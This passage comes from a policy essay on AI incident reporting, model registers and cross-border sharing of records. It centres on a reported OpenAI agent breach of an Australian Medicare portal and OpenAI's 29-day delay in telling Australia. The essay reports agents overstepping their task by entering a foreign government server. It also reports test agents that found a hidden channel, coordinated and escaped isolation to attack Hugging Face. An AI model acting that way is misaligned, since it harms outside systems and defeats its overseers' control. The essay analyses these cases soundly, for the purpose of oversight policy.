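| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 22 September | 12 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials, who had not yet contacted the company |

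OpenAI says it waited the 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that it also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

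A complete account is more useful than a partial one, but waiting for it delayed the warning. For 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server that criminals could also have used, while the agency responsible for it did not. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so it had apparently been open all summer. Stone argues that OpenAI had a responsibility to tell the government once it found out, even though it had never intended the agent to break in.

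### What the reporting laws would have required

OpenAI is based in California, sells its models in the EU and will have to register in New York. The table shows how four laws and bills would have applied to the Medicare breach if each had been in force that August. The dates in the last column are counted from 12 August and apply only if the breach was reportable.

| Law or bill | Would officials have had OpenAI or the model on file? | Was the breach reportable? | Who would have received the report, and by when? |
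|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No, there is no register | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, by 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company only | Probably not | DIGIT, by 15 August |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The model, if the EU's duty to notify covered it | Open to argument | AI Office, "without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The company only | Probably | Under Secretary of Commerce, by 15 August |

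The breach probably falls outside the two state laws because it hurt nobody and, as far as the published accounts show, the agent did not deceive OpenAI. It probably also falls outside Illinois's law, which draws on the other two.

The FRONTIER Act covers a loss of control even if it hurts nobody. An agent has arguably escaped control if it breaks into a foreign government's server when its developer wanted spending figures. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have replied that the agent was still pursuing its assigned task and that staff could have stopped it at any time.

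The breach raises the same doubts under the EU's rules as the Hugging Face case, about attacks on outsiders and the research exemption. The victim's location may also matter. The European Commission asked about victims in the EU, which suggests it might treat a breach confined to Australia as less urgent.

None of these reporting duties would have obliged anyone to tell Australia. New York's officials may pass incident reports to other government bodies but do not have to. The EU's reports can also go to national authorities, but only those of its member states. An official in Sacramento or Brussels could therefore have read about the breach in August and lawfully not told Australia. Australia's existing privacy law would not have filled the gap, because it requires only the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and only when the breach involves personal information. There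 is no sign that the agent obtained any.

### What a register would have changed

Australian officials knew without a register that OpenAI built frontier models. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that September and says Altman did not mention the breach.

A list of models would have helped only slightly more. It might have shown that OpenAI had a particular internal model, but not that the company was running agents with weakened safeguards on the open internet. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues would reveal more, because developers would report which tasks their internal models do and how long they run without human steering. An official reading such an entry could have asked what stopped the agents from reaching other people's servers. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could have asked the same question during their six-monthly examinations.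 In both cases the information would have gone to the developer's home government, and Australia would have depended on that government to act.

A register could have helped indirectly by giving OpenAI an office to contact. New York and the EU have each built a portal where developers file, and the officials who run such a portal should recognise an email about a misbehaving model as urgent. Staff at Services Australia had no particular reason to expect such an email, and one headed as a vulnerability report looked like many others. This supports having an authority with a staffed contact point, which a government could set up without registering anyone.

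A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would have done the most to shorten OpenAI's 29 days of silence. If Australia had imposed one, it would have received the news by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have shortened the delay by two weeks. A duty to report only to an American authority would have helped Australia only if that authority had a contact in Canberra and passed the news on.

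No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident. A company that never reviews its old test runs has little to report, and OpenAI reviewed its own only after the Hugging Face case. A regulator could require such reviews. When it heard of the July break-in, it could have asked whether OpenAI's agents had entered any other systems and set a date for the answer. The regulator would need the power to demand information, which the European Commission gained over these developers on 2 August.

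Australia was responsible for most of the delay in the last twelve days. Even if the report had been sent immediately, some of that time would have been lost while it sat in the wrong inbox or before one agency told another.

### The review and its recommendations

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The prime minister's department (PM&C) ran it with several other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia's role is a little awkward, because its own slow response played a part in the events under review. However, the published text, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, does cover the government's handling of the case, including how agencies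 share information, as well as developers' reporting duties and the criminal law.

Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but the recommendations are cautious. One is for the government to "consider" compulsory reporting, within a set time, of incidents such as misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber intrusions by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

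One option the government is also considering would make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models, which would be a world first, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. The new crime would avoid the problem that an AI agent cannot have a guilty mind. It was not clear in November whether the Medicare breach broke any existing Australian law.

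The offence could also make incidents harder to discover. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that risks prosecution for what it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues raised a similar worry about safety testing and suggested protecting companies from liability for what they report. Australia could limit the offence in a similar way, for instance by treating a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

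### Six duties and no register

On the day he released the recommendations, Albanese announced a firmer plan. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have six duties, listed by So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
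- notify the government of incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
- adapt as standards and technology change.

The plan does not include registration or a duty to notify the government that a model exists. The regulator might still learn of models through the independent assessments, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might, but an assessor first has to know what to ask for. The plan also covers security during development, which should include internal models such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, but without some form of filing, the regulator would depend on developers to mention those models.

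Australia's proposed duty to report incidents fits the Medicare case much better than the American state laws do. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the government "rapidly", and The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) gives misaligned behaviour as an example of a reportable incident. Neither mentions a minimum level of harm. Under this duty, OpenAI would have had to notify the Australian government directly, but the deadline would be unclear until the law defined "rapidly" in hours or days.

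It is less clear which companies the law would cover. The government's definition of frontier AI, as The New Indian Express reports it, covers the most advanced models of the day and gives no compute threshold. That definition will not go out of date, but a company with the fifth- or tenth-best model cannot tell from it whether the law applies. The duties would also apply only to companies that want to operate in Australia, such as OpenAI. But an agent can reach an Australian server from anywhere, and a developer with no Australian customers would have little to fear from the regulator.

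The new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant" penalties, but by 10 November the government had not given amounts. Xinhua reported that legislation would create the regulator, while So wrote that the government had already established it. Xinhua's account is more likely to be right, since a body needs a statute before it can fine anyone.

Reports also differ on when that statute will arrive. After Albanese first promised national AI standards in July, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, whereas CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported that the standards would pass by then. On the day of the November announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted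 that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. Because the penalties were still undecided, the government seems unlikely to do more than introduce the bill by early 2027. The bill is also due to cover copyright and the power supply of data centres, which are both contentious in Australia and could delay the safety duties.

The bill's treatment of data centres could give the regulator some of the information a register would. According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), a September consultation paper proposed rules for centres of 30 megawatts or more, along with safety conditions for frontier training. If each AI chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 30-megawatt centre can run 20,000 chips. At an average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. A list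 of such centres would show roughly where in Australia a company could train a frontier model. The computers that ran OpenAI's agent were probably abroad, so the list would not have included them.

Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and that the country needed to attract AI training. She has a point, because Australia could inspect a data centre on its own territory, while its main threat against a foreign developer is exclusion from a fairly small market. But this matters less for incident reports than for inspections, because OpenAI wants to keep its Australian customers and can email a report promptly with almost no effort.

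The EU and California already had duties to report incidents in force when Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", though Australia may prove to be first with the criminal offence.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea also legislated earlier, with an AI Basic Act that took effect on 22 January 2026. A decree under the act sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for the safety duties, the same figure as in California and New York. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the science ministry the results. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country.

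This gives the ministry something like a file on each developer it covers, without a separate register. The Act itself sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a single incident. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects South Korea's market or users, so the ministry would have had little basis for requiring a report on the Medicare breach. If the same agent had entered a Korean portal, OpenAI would have had to respond under its own risk plan, but the Act would not have set a deadline for telling the government.

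The United Kingdom still relies on agreements with developers, although in July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. Britain's existing rules on network security set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, cuts the deadline for a first warning to 24 hours. Both place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems suffer the incident, such as a hospital or an energy company. In a case like Australia's, that organisation would have had nothing to report until the developer told it what had happened.

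## How authorities could share what their registers hold

A California or EU official who learned of the Medicare breach would have needed legal authority to tell the Australian government. California's law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

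The EU's AI Act is more open to sharing. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that European officials could use this to share incident reports with American counterparts. But sharing is optional, and the article covers only "regulatory authorities", which may exclude CAISI and Britain's institute because they don't regulate anyone.

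### Four kinds of information

One incident report can contain several kinds of information that need different handling. In Narayan's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and coordinated the attack.

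The break-in is now public. But a company would normally treat an unreleased model as a trade secret, and the hidden channel between the agents is a security detail that could help someone else escape a similar test. If an intelligence agency studied whether a hostile state could repeat the attack, its findings would be classified. Officials would therefore do better to label each entry in a record separately than to mark the whole record secret.

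| Kind | Examples | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Names of registered developers, published safety frameworks, reports on released models | Anyone |
| Trade secrets | Exact training compute, model design, unreleased models, planned training runs | Authorities that supervise the same developer and can legally keep its secrets |
| Security details | How a developer guards its parameters, ways around safeguards, flaws that an agent exploited | Cyber or biological security agencies, and whoever must repair the flaw |
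| Classified findings | Government tests that draw on secret intelligence | Officials with security clearance, and allies under an intelligence agreement |

Authorities don't need an agreement to share information that is already public. CSIS sees an emerging consensus, across American states and other countries, that developers should publish their safety frameworks, and officials anywhere can read published frameworks online.

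Trade secrets are harder to share. An American federal employee who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime, so the office proposed in the FRONTIER Act would need permission from Congress or the developer before sending trade secrets abroad. Kolt and colleagues would choose government recipients based on their information security, technical competence, power to act and independence. Few bodies have all four, and neither DIGIT nor CAISI does.

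When a government shares a classified finding, the recipient usually cannot pass it on without that government's permission. The EU and the United States have had an agreement since 2007 on protecting each other's classified information, but it doesn't oblige either to share any. If secret American tests showed that a model could help design a weapon, the United States might tell the United Kingdom but not the EU, even though only the EU could order the developer to withdraw the model.

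### New York's channel to other states

In September 2026 Narayan proposed sharing New York's reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use for confidential files. DIGIT could do this without a new law because it is part of the Department of Financial Services.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, runs two systems that fit this description. Companies apply for licences through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, and officials use the State Examination System to examine companies and share the results. DIGIT could post an incident report on either system and choose which states' officials may open it. That would be safer than emailing copies, and DIGIT could see who had read the report.

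The most relevant legal protection is a 2008 federal law on mortgage licensing, which Congress later extended to other financial services. Under the law, information entered into the licensing system keeps the confidentiality it had under state or federal law, even after officials elsewhere have read it. New York's exemption from public-records requests applies only in New York, so without further protection, a journalist who could not get a report there might obtain it under another state's law.

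However, the federal law protects sharing only among officials who oversee financial services, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles AI incidents, is not a financial regulator. California's financial regulator could perhaps read a report from New York, but might lose the protection by passing it to the emergency office. A developer could also argue that Congress never meant a law about lenders to cover AI safety reports. The two states could sign a confidentiality agreement, but a court might rule that this cannot override a public-records law.

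The federal protection covers only state and federal officials, so New York would need a separate arrangement to share information with a foreign authority. Its financial regulators already exchange information with the home supervisors of foreign banks that have branches in the state. But the US Constitution requires a state to get Congress's consent before making an agreement with a foreign power. States commonly avoid this requirement by signing non-binding memoranda, which would let New York send a warning abroad but would not entitle a foreign authority to receive one.

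Even with a better channel, authorities cannot share reports that nobody files, and New York's narrow definition of an incident means many events need not be reported. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the EU's reporting duty will have similar gaps unless officials interpret it in light of its purpose. It cites the Medicare breach and a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, as examples of what could go unreported.

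### The federal opt-in for attorneys general

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would share reports with state attorneys general who opt in. They could receive the incident reports that developers and members of the public send to the Under Secretary, large developers' reports on catastrophic risk, and those developers' regular summaries of risks from internal use. They could opt in separately to receive the private verifiers' reports. Attorneys general would also get each large developer's annual audit, but only after the developer had removed trade secrets and security details.

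This gives states more than Narayan's proposal, under which New York would decide what to share and with whom. But the opt-in in the U.S. House of Representatives bill depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so states might never be able to use it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to limit access to people with "a specific need to know", and it seems unlikely that all fifty attorneys general would have such a need for every report.

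Attorneys general are also an odd choice of reader, because few of them employ anyone who can judge whether an agent's escape from a test was serious. They can sue developers, and under the bill they could collect the daily penalty from a company that failed to register. A developer that expects fifty potential opponents in court to read its reports will have its lawyers draft them, and will probably volunteer less. Narayan's channel would mostly reach regulators, who have more use for a candid report.

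The opt-in could change along with the rest of the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November that would make federal law a floor. If states could keep stricter laws, New York's register would survive alongside the federal one, and officials would have to match the two. Under the July text, which would displace most of the state rules, the opt-in would have been the states' main source of information.

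### How regulators in other fields exchange records

Kolt and colleagues note that companies in finance, health care and other industries have long reported safety information. Financial and health care regulators also exchange information across borders, as do nuclear authorities.

More than 120 securities regulators have signed a memorandum that their international association, IOSCO, adopted in 2002. Under it, a regulator investigating suspicious trades can ask a foreign signatory for bank and brokerage records, the identity of an account's real owner, or a witness's statement. The memorandum is not legally binding, but before joining, each regulator must convince the others that its national law lets it obtain such records and hand them over. IOSCO pressed members that could not qualify, and some countries changed their laws as a result.

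One clause that would be especially useful for AI bars a securities regulator from refusing a request merely because the conduct under investigation would be legal in its own country. With a similar clause, the European AI Office could ask New York about a theft of model parameters that had hurt nobody, even though New York's law would not treat the theft as an incident.

The comparison fails in two respects. First, securities regulators mainly answer requests, so someone must already suspect a problem, and nobody in Australia suspected one before September. Second, they can get evidence from banks and brokers who have no stake in the outcome, while most of the evidence about an AI agent belongs to the developer under investigation. Neither CAISI nor Britain's institute could pass the entrance test, either, because they cannot compel a company to hand over anything.

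Medicines agencies exchange information that is closer to what an AI register would hold. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have had a confidentiality arrangement since 2003, under which they discuss safety concerns, pending decisions and inspections, though neither has to share anything. Before the FDA sends confidential material, the foreign agency must state in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the material and promise not to disclose it without permission.

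Even these close partners took much longer to agree to share trade secrets. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share trade secrets from drug inspections with foreign governments that the agency had certified as able to protect them. The FDA and the EU signed a commitment to do so in 2017, fourteen years after their first arrangement. AI authorities could save some of that time by copying the commitment's wording, but an American authority would probably still need a statute like the 2012 one.

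Drug companies also have a reason to cooperate that AI developers lack. A company seeking approval in both markets benefits if the two agencies resolve their questions together, so it will often consent to the exchange. An AI developer gets no approval from registering, and a second authority that reads its file may ask more questions.

The third example is a binding treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April, the Soviet Union told other countries only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. Under the convention, when a release of radioactive material may affect other countries, a state must warn them immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and send further information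 as it becomes available. Each state also names a contact point, which must be available at all times.

The convention on notification of nuclear accidents is the best model for a case like the Medicare breach. The duty to notify depends on who may suffer harm, so a country would receive the warning even if the developer had no customers there. It also requires very little confidential information. But the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify. Nuclear accidents create less need for one, because any country with a radiation detector can catch a neighbour that says nothing, while an agent's break-in may leave no sign that its victim notices. The convention also binds states, and a state can't pass on a warning that its own companies haven't given it. An AI version would therefore depend on each country first having an adequate duty to report incidents. The convention makes notification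 of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, and governments would surely want a similar exception for military AI.

### Why the records do not match

Even if two authorities agreed to exchange everything, they would have trouble telling which of their entries referred to the same thing.

| Law or bill | What the authority lists | Compute threshold | Main events that companies must report |
|---|---|---|---|
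| New York's RAISE Act | Companies | 10^26, plus a revenue test | Mostly events that kill, injure or cause catastrophic damage |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Companies | 10^26, plus revenue and spending tests | Also theft or loss of control that hurts nobody |
| EU AI Act | Models | 10^25 | Serious security breaches, and malfunctions that lead to listed harms |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public | None | Illegal content |

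Suppose the AI Office receives a notification of a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations and asks DIGIT about it. DIGIT has no entries for individual models, and it will have the developer's name and ownership details only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer has five unreleased models, DIGIT cannot tell which one the notification concerns.

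The tenfold gap between thresholds is the easier problem to fix, because authorities could agree to exchange records only on models above 10^26 operations. But they might disagree about which models those are, because the EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, and the American definition does not mention it. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data for it, the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^26. In New York, the developer could argue that the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

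Definitions of an incident differ more deeply. *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 review of national rules, quotes Chinese measures that require providers to stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. An American official who asked China for its incident reports might receive many about forbidden speech and none about AI agents that had escaped control.

Specialists also disagree about what counts as an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. They differed over whether an incident requires actual damage or includes near misses, and whether deliberate misuse counts when the system has worked as designed. Some also wanted to include gradual effects such as widespread job losses, which would be almost impossible to enter in a register because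 they have no date or single cause.

These differences are partly due to haste. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several legislatures have since acted, and each made its own changes. Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that even laws as similar as those of New York and California create more friction than coherence. That is a fair criticism of the paperwork, but the two states' records would still be much easier to combine with each other than with Europe's.

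### What a minimum common record would need

Authorities could exchange useful records without first agreeing on one law. For each model they would need six entries:

- the developer's legal name and its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis to tell companies apart;
- a reference number for the model from the first authority to register it, and the number of any earlier model from the same training run;
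- a range for training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26, and the counting method;
- whether the model is in training, in internal use, on sale or available to download;
- the authority that holds the full file;
- a contact at that authority and one at the developer, both available at any hour.

Each authority could tell from a range whether its own threshold applied, but it would learn little about how the developer had built the model. The reference number addresses a problem The Future Society describes, in which investigators cannot tell which system was involved in an incident, how it had been modified or where else it was running.

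No existing register has all six entries, though DIGIT could probably use its power to write rules to ask for those it lacks.

Incidents need a separate form because a warning has to reach other authorities faster than a register entry does. Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires an incident report to name the victim's country. That detail would have shown an official in August that Australia needed to know. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and if the form named the country, the first recipient would know where to send one.

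The form could handle conflicting definitions with a few yes-or-no questions about whether anyone was hurt, whether someone stole the model's parameters, whether the developer lost control of the model, and whether the model deceived its developer or entered somebody else's systems. Each authority could then apply its own law to the same answers. A theft without injuries would be a reportable incident in the EU and background information in New York, but both authorities would have a record of it.

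The developer should also confirm that it has kept the relevant logs. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must preserve. A foreign victim that learns of an attack three months later will have little to investigate if the developer has deleted the logs.

Filling in the form would have to be compulsory, at least for serious incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found that voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The Future Society's experts leaned towards requiring reports of severe incidents and offering a voluntary channel for near misses. Companies would probably resist this less, but the Medicare breach did so little damage that a developer might have considered reporting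 it optional.

In the United States, Congress could introduce a common form without any state having to amend its law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, Illinois and New York let developers meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. These provisions cover only federal standards, so a developer could not use a European filing to meet its duties in New York.

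### Copies, queries and theft

Hackers have attacked registers in two of the fields that AI authorities might imitate. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and read companies' results before publication, and traders used the information to make more than $4 million. In late 2020, hackers took documents about a Covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. They posted some of the documents online after altering part of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in the vaccine.

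Each additional authority that holds a full copy of the records raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one breach is then about 18% with ten holders and about 64% with fifty, roughly the number of state attorneys general. The 2% is only an assumption, but the chance rises steeply at any plausible figure. A thief would also target the authority with the weakest security, so strong security at another authority would do little to protect the shared records.

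A single international database would therefore be a poor design. Each authority could instead keep its own files and share only the short common record as an index. A foreign official who needed more would ask the authority holding the file, which would log the request and send only the relevant entries. A thief who stole the index would learn which companies had large unreleased models. Competitors would pay for that information, but it would not help anyone copy a model or get around its safeguards.

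An authority could let visiting foreign officials read its most sensitive entries on its premises but forbid them to take notes or copies, although their governments might distrust a report that they couldn't keep. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose the same conditions on auditors who read their documents. The bill also provides for rules on sending reports securely to the states, but it leaves the details to the Under Secretary.

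These precautions suit an inquiry that lasts for months, but they are too slow for a warning, which should go straight to the contact point of the country affected. The warning would contain little more than the date, the system that the model entered and the flaw it used. Details of the flaw are dangerous until someone repairs it, but the victim needs them to make the repair, and an authority can send them to the victim's cyber security agency without telling anyone else.

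## Autumn 2026: the call for an international monitoring body and the obstacles to it

Authorities that want to exchange records need somebody to set the format, keep the index and call a meeting when a warning is serious. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for an international institution that could do this work. The Office of the President of the Republic of Finland published their appeal as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

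Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Spain, Norway, Finland, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Australia's Anthony Albanese also signed, two days after his office had learned of the Medicare breach. The number of countries had risen to 21 a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and to 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China did not join, and Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent.

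### An institution without a layer beneath it

The signatories make three requests. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, with compulsory testing before deployment and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

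The last request is the most ambitious, but its wording commits nobody to anything. An institution that enables verification could inspect laboratories itself or only publish methods for others to use. The text does not mention national authorities or registers, which were the starting point of the scientists' 2024 plan from Venice. Without them, it is hard to see how the institution would know when to convene anyone, since it might learn of a dangerous capability only from the company's own announcement.

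The request for testing before deployment also misses models that a company never deploys, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text that supplied some of what the first had lacked, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and to oversight by those authorities throughout a model's life. The developers promise to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

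The declaration is weaker on incidents. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and warning one another quickly, but promise only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. They do not propose a register. Britain signed, but its AI Security Institute cannot compel developers to do anything, so it is unclear which British body would carry out the oversight.

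Nine countries signed in Paris. Britain, France and Japan had not joined the September call at its launch, while Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. The ninth country was Sierra Leone. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Google, Meta or xAI.

The Paris declaration also credits earlier work by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. It mentions the group's AI meeting at Evian and the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. Canada and Germany signed the September call at its launch, and Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed the Paris declaration. Five of the seven have backed at least one of the two texts. But the G7 works by consensus, so it cannot adopt a plan for international oversight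 while the United States objects.

### What Brussels, Washington and Beijing want

Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call as president of the European Commission. Her signature does not commit the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which signed at the launch. The Commission loses little by supporting the call, since it already requires information from developers. It would gain if other countries required the same filings, because European companies could no longer complain that they alone had to make them.

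President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Kratsios wanted each country to build its own capacity to understand the technology and to write its own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

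The argument about growth is a fair objection to rules that delay a model's release, but a weak one to requiring a short filing. The case for national rules is stronger, because American voters cannot remove the officials of a world body, and countries without frontier developers might use it to slow down those that have them. But a country that followed Kratsios's advice might well set up its own authority, and a network of registers needs such national authorities. He objects to a world body above them, which does not rule out their exchanging warnings.

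Chinese officials speak much more favourably of international rules. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater say. He called for better systems for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to found in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He had already promised on 31 July to work on these questions through the UN (China Daily, 2026).

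China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States blocks it. Fu did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories, and China's own filing rules exempt models that companies keep for internal use. His dislike of small circles may also explain why China stayed out of a call whose first signatories were mostly American allies, though the call's third request fits his stated position well.

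Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks should proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to create the monitoring body. The General Assembly could create one by majority vote, or willing states could sign a treaty, but neither approach could bind a country that refused.

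The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. In September, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel can assess evidence but has no power to demand it from companies. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China, but it too works by consensus.

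### Two rivals and the fear of falling behind

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an institution without those two countries would lack direct authority over most of the laboratories it was meant to monitor. Those who favour starting without them can point out that rivals sometimes cooperate to prevent accidents that neither wants. Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a dialogue about risks and benefits, according to Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

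The agreement covers very little so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, before the dialogue had taken place, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that it should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

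Cooperation on accidents is easier than cooperation on restraint, because a government that slows its companies may let the other country take the lead. A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each of two governments values mutual restraint at 3 points, an open race at 1, and restraining its companies while the other races at 0. The remaining outcome is racing while the other holds back.

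If a government values that outcome at 2, because even the leader could lose control of a badly tested model, it does better to hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If it values that outcome at 4, because it expects lasting economic or military dominance, it does better to race whatever the other does. In that case, only a penalty for racing or a lower estimate of what winning is worth would lead it to hold back, however much it trusts the other side.

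The scores are invented, but they help distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. Better verification helps a government that would prefer mutual restraint and doubts its rival, but not one that wants to win. Trump's remarks about growth and leadership suggest that he values winning highly, though his agreement with China suggests that he also sees some shared danger.

Registration and incident reports largely avoid this problem, since a company can file a form without slowing its research. But they create a smaller version of it, because a rival would learn from a list of planned training runs how far ahead or behind it was. Warnings about accidents reveal much less, so they are the more realistic place for the two countries to start.

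### Military work and the limits of inspection

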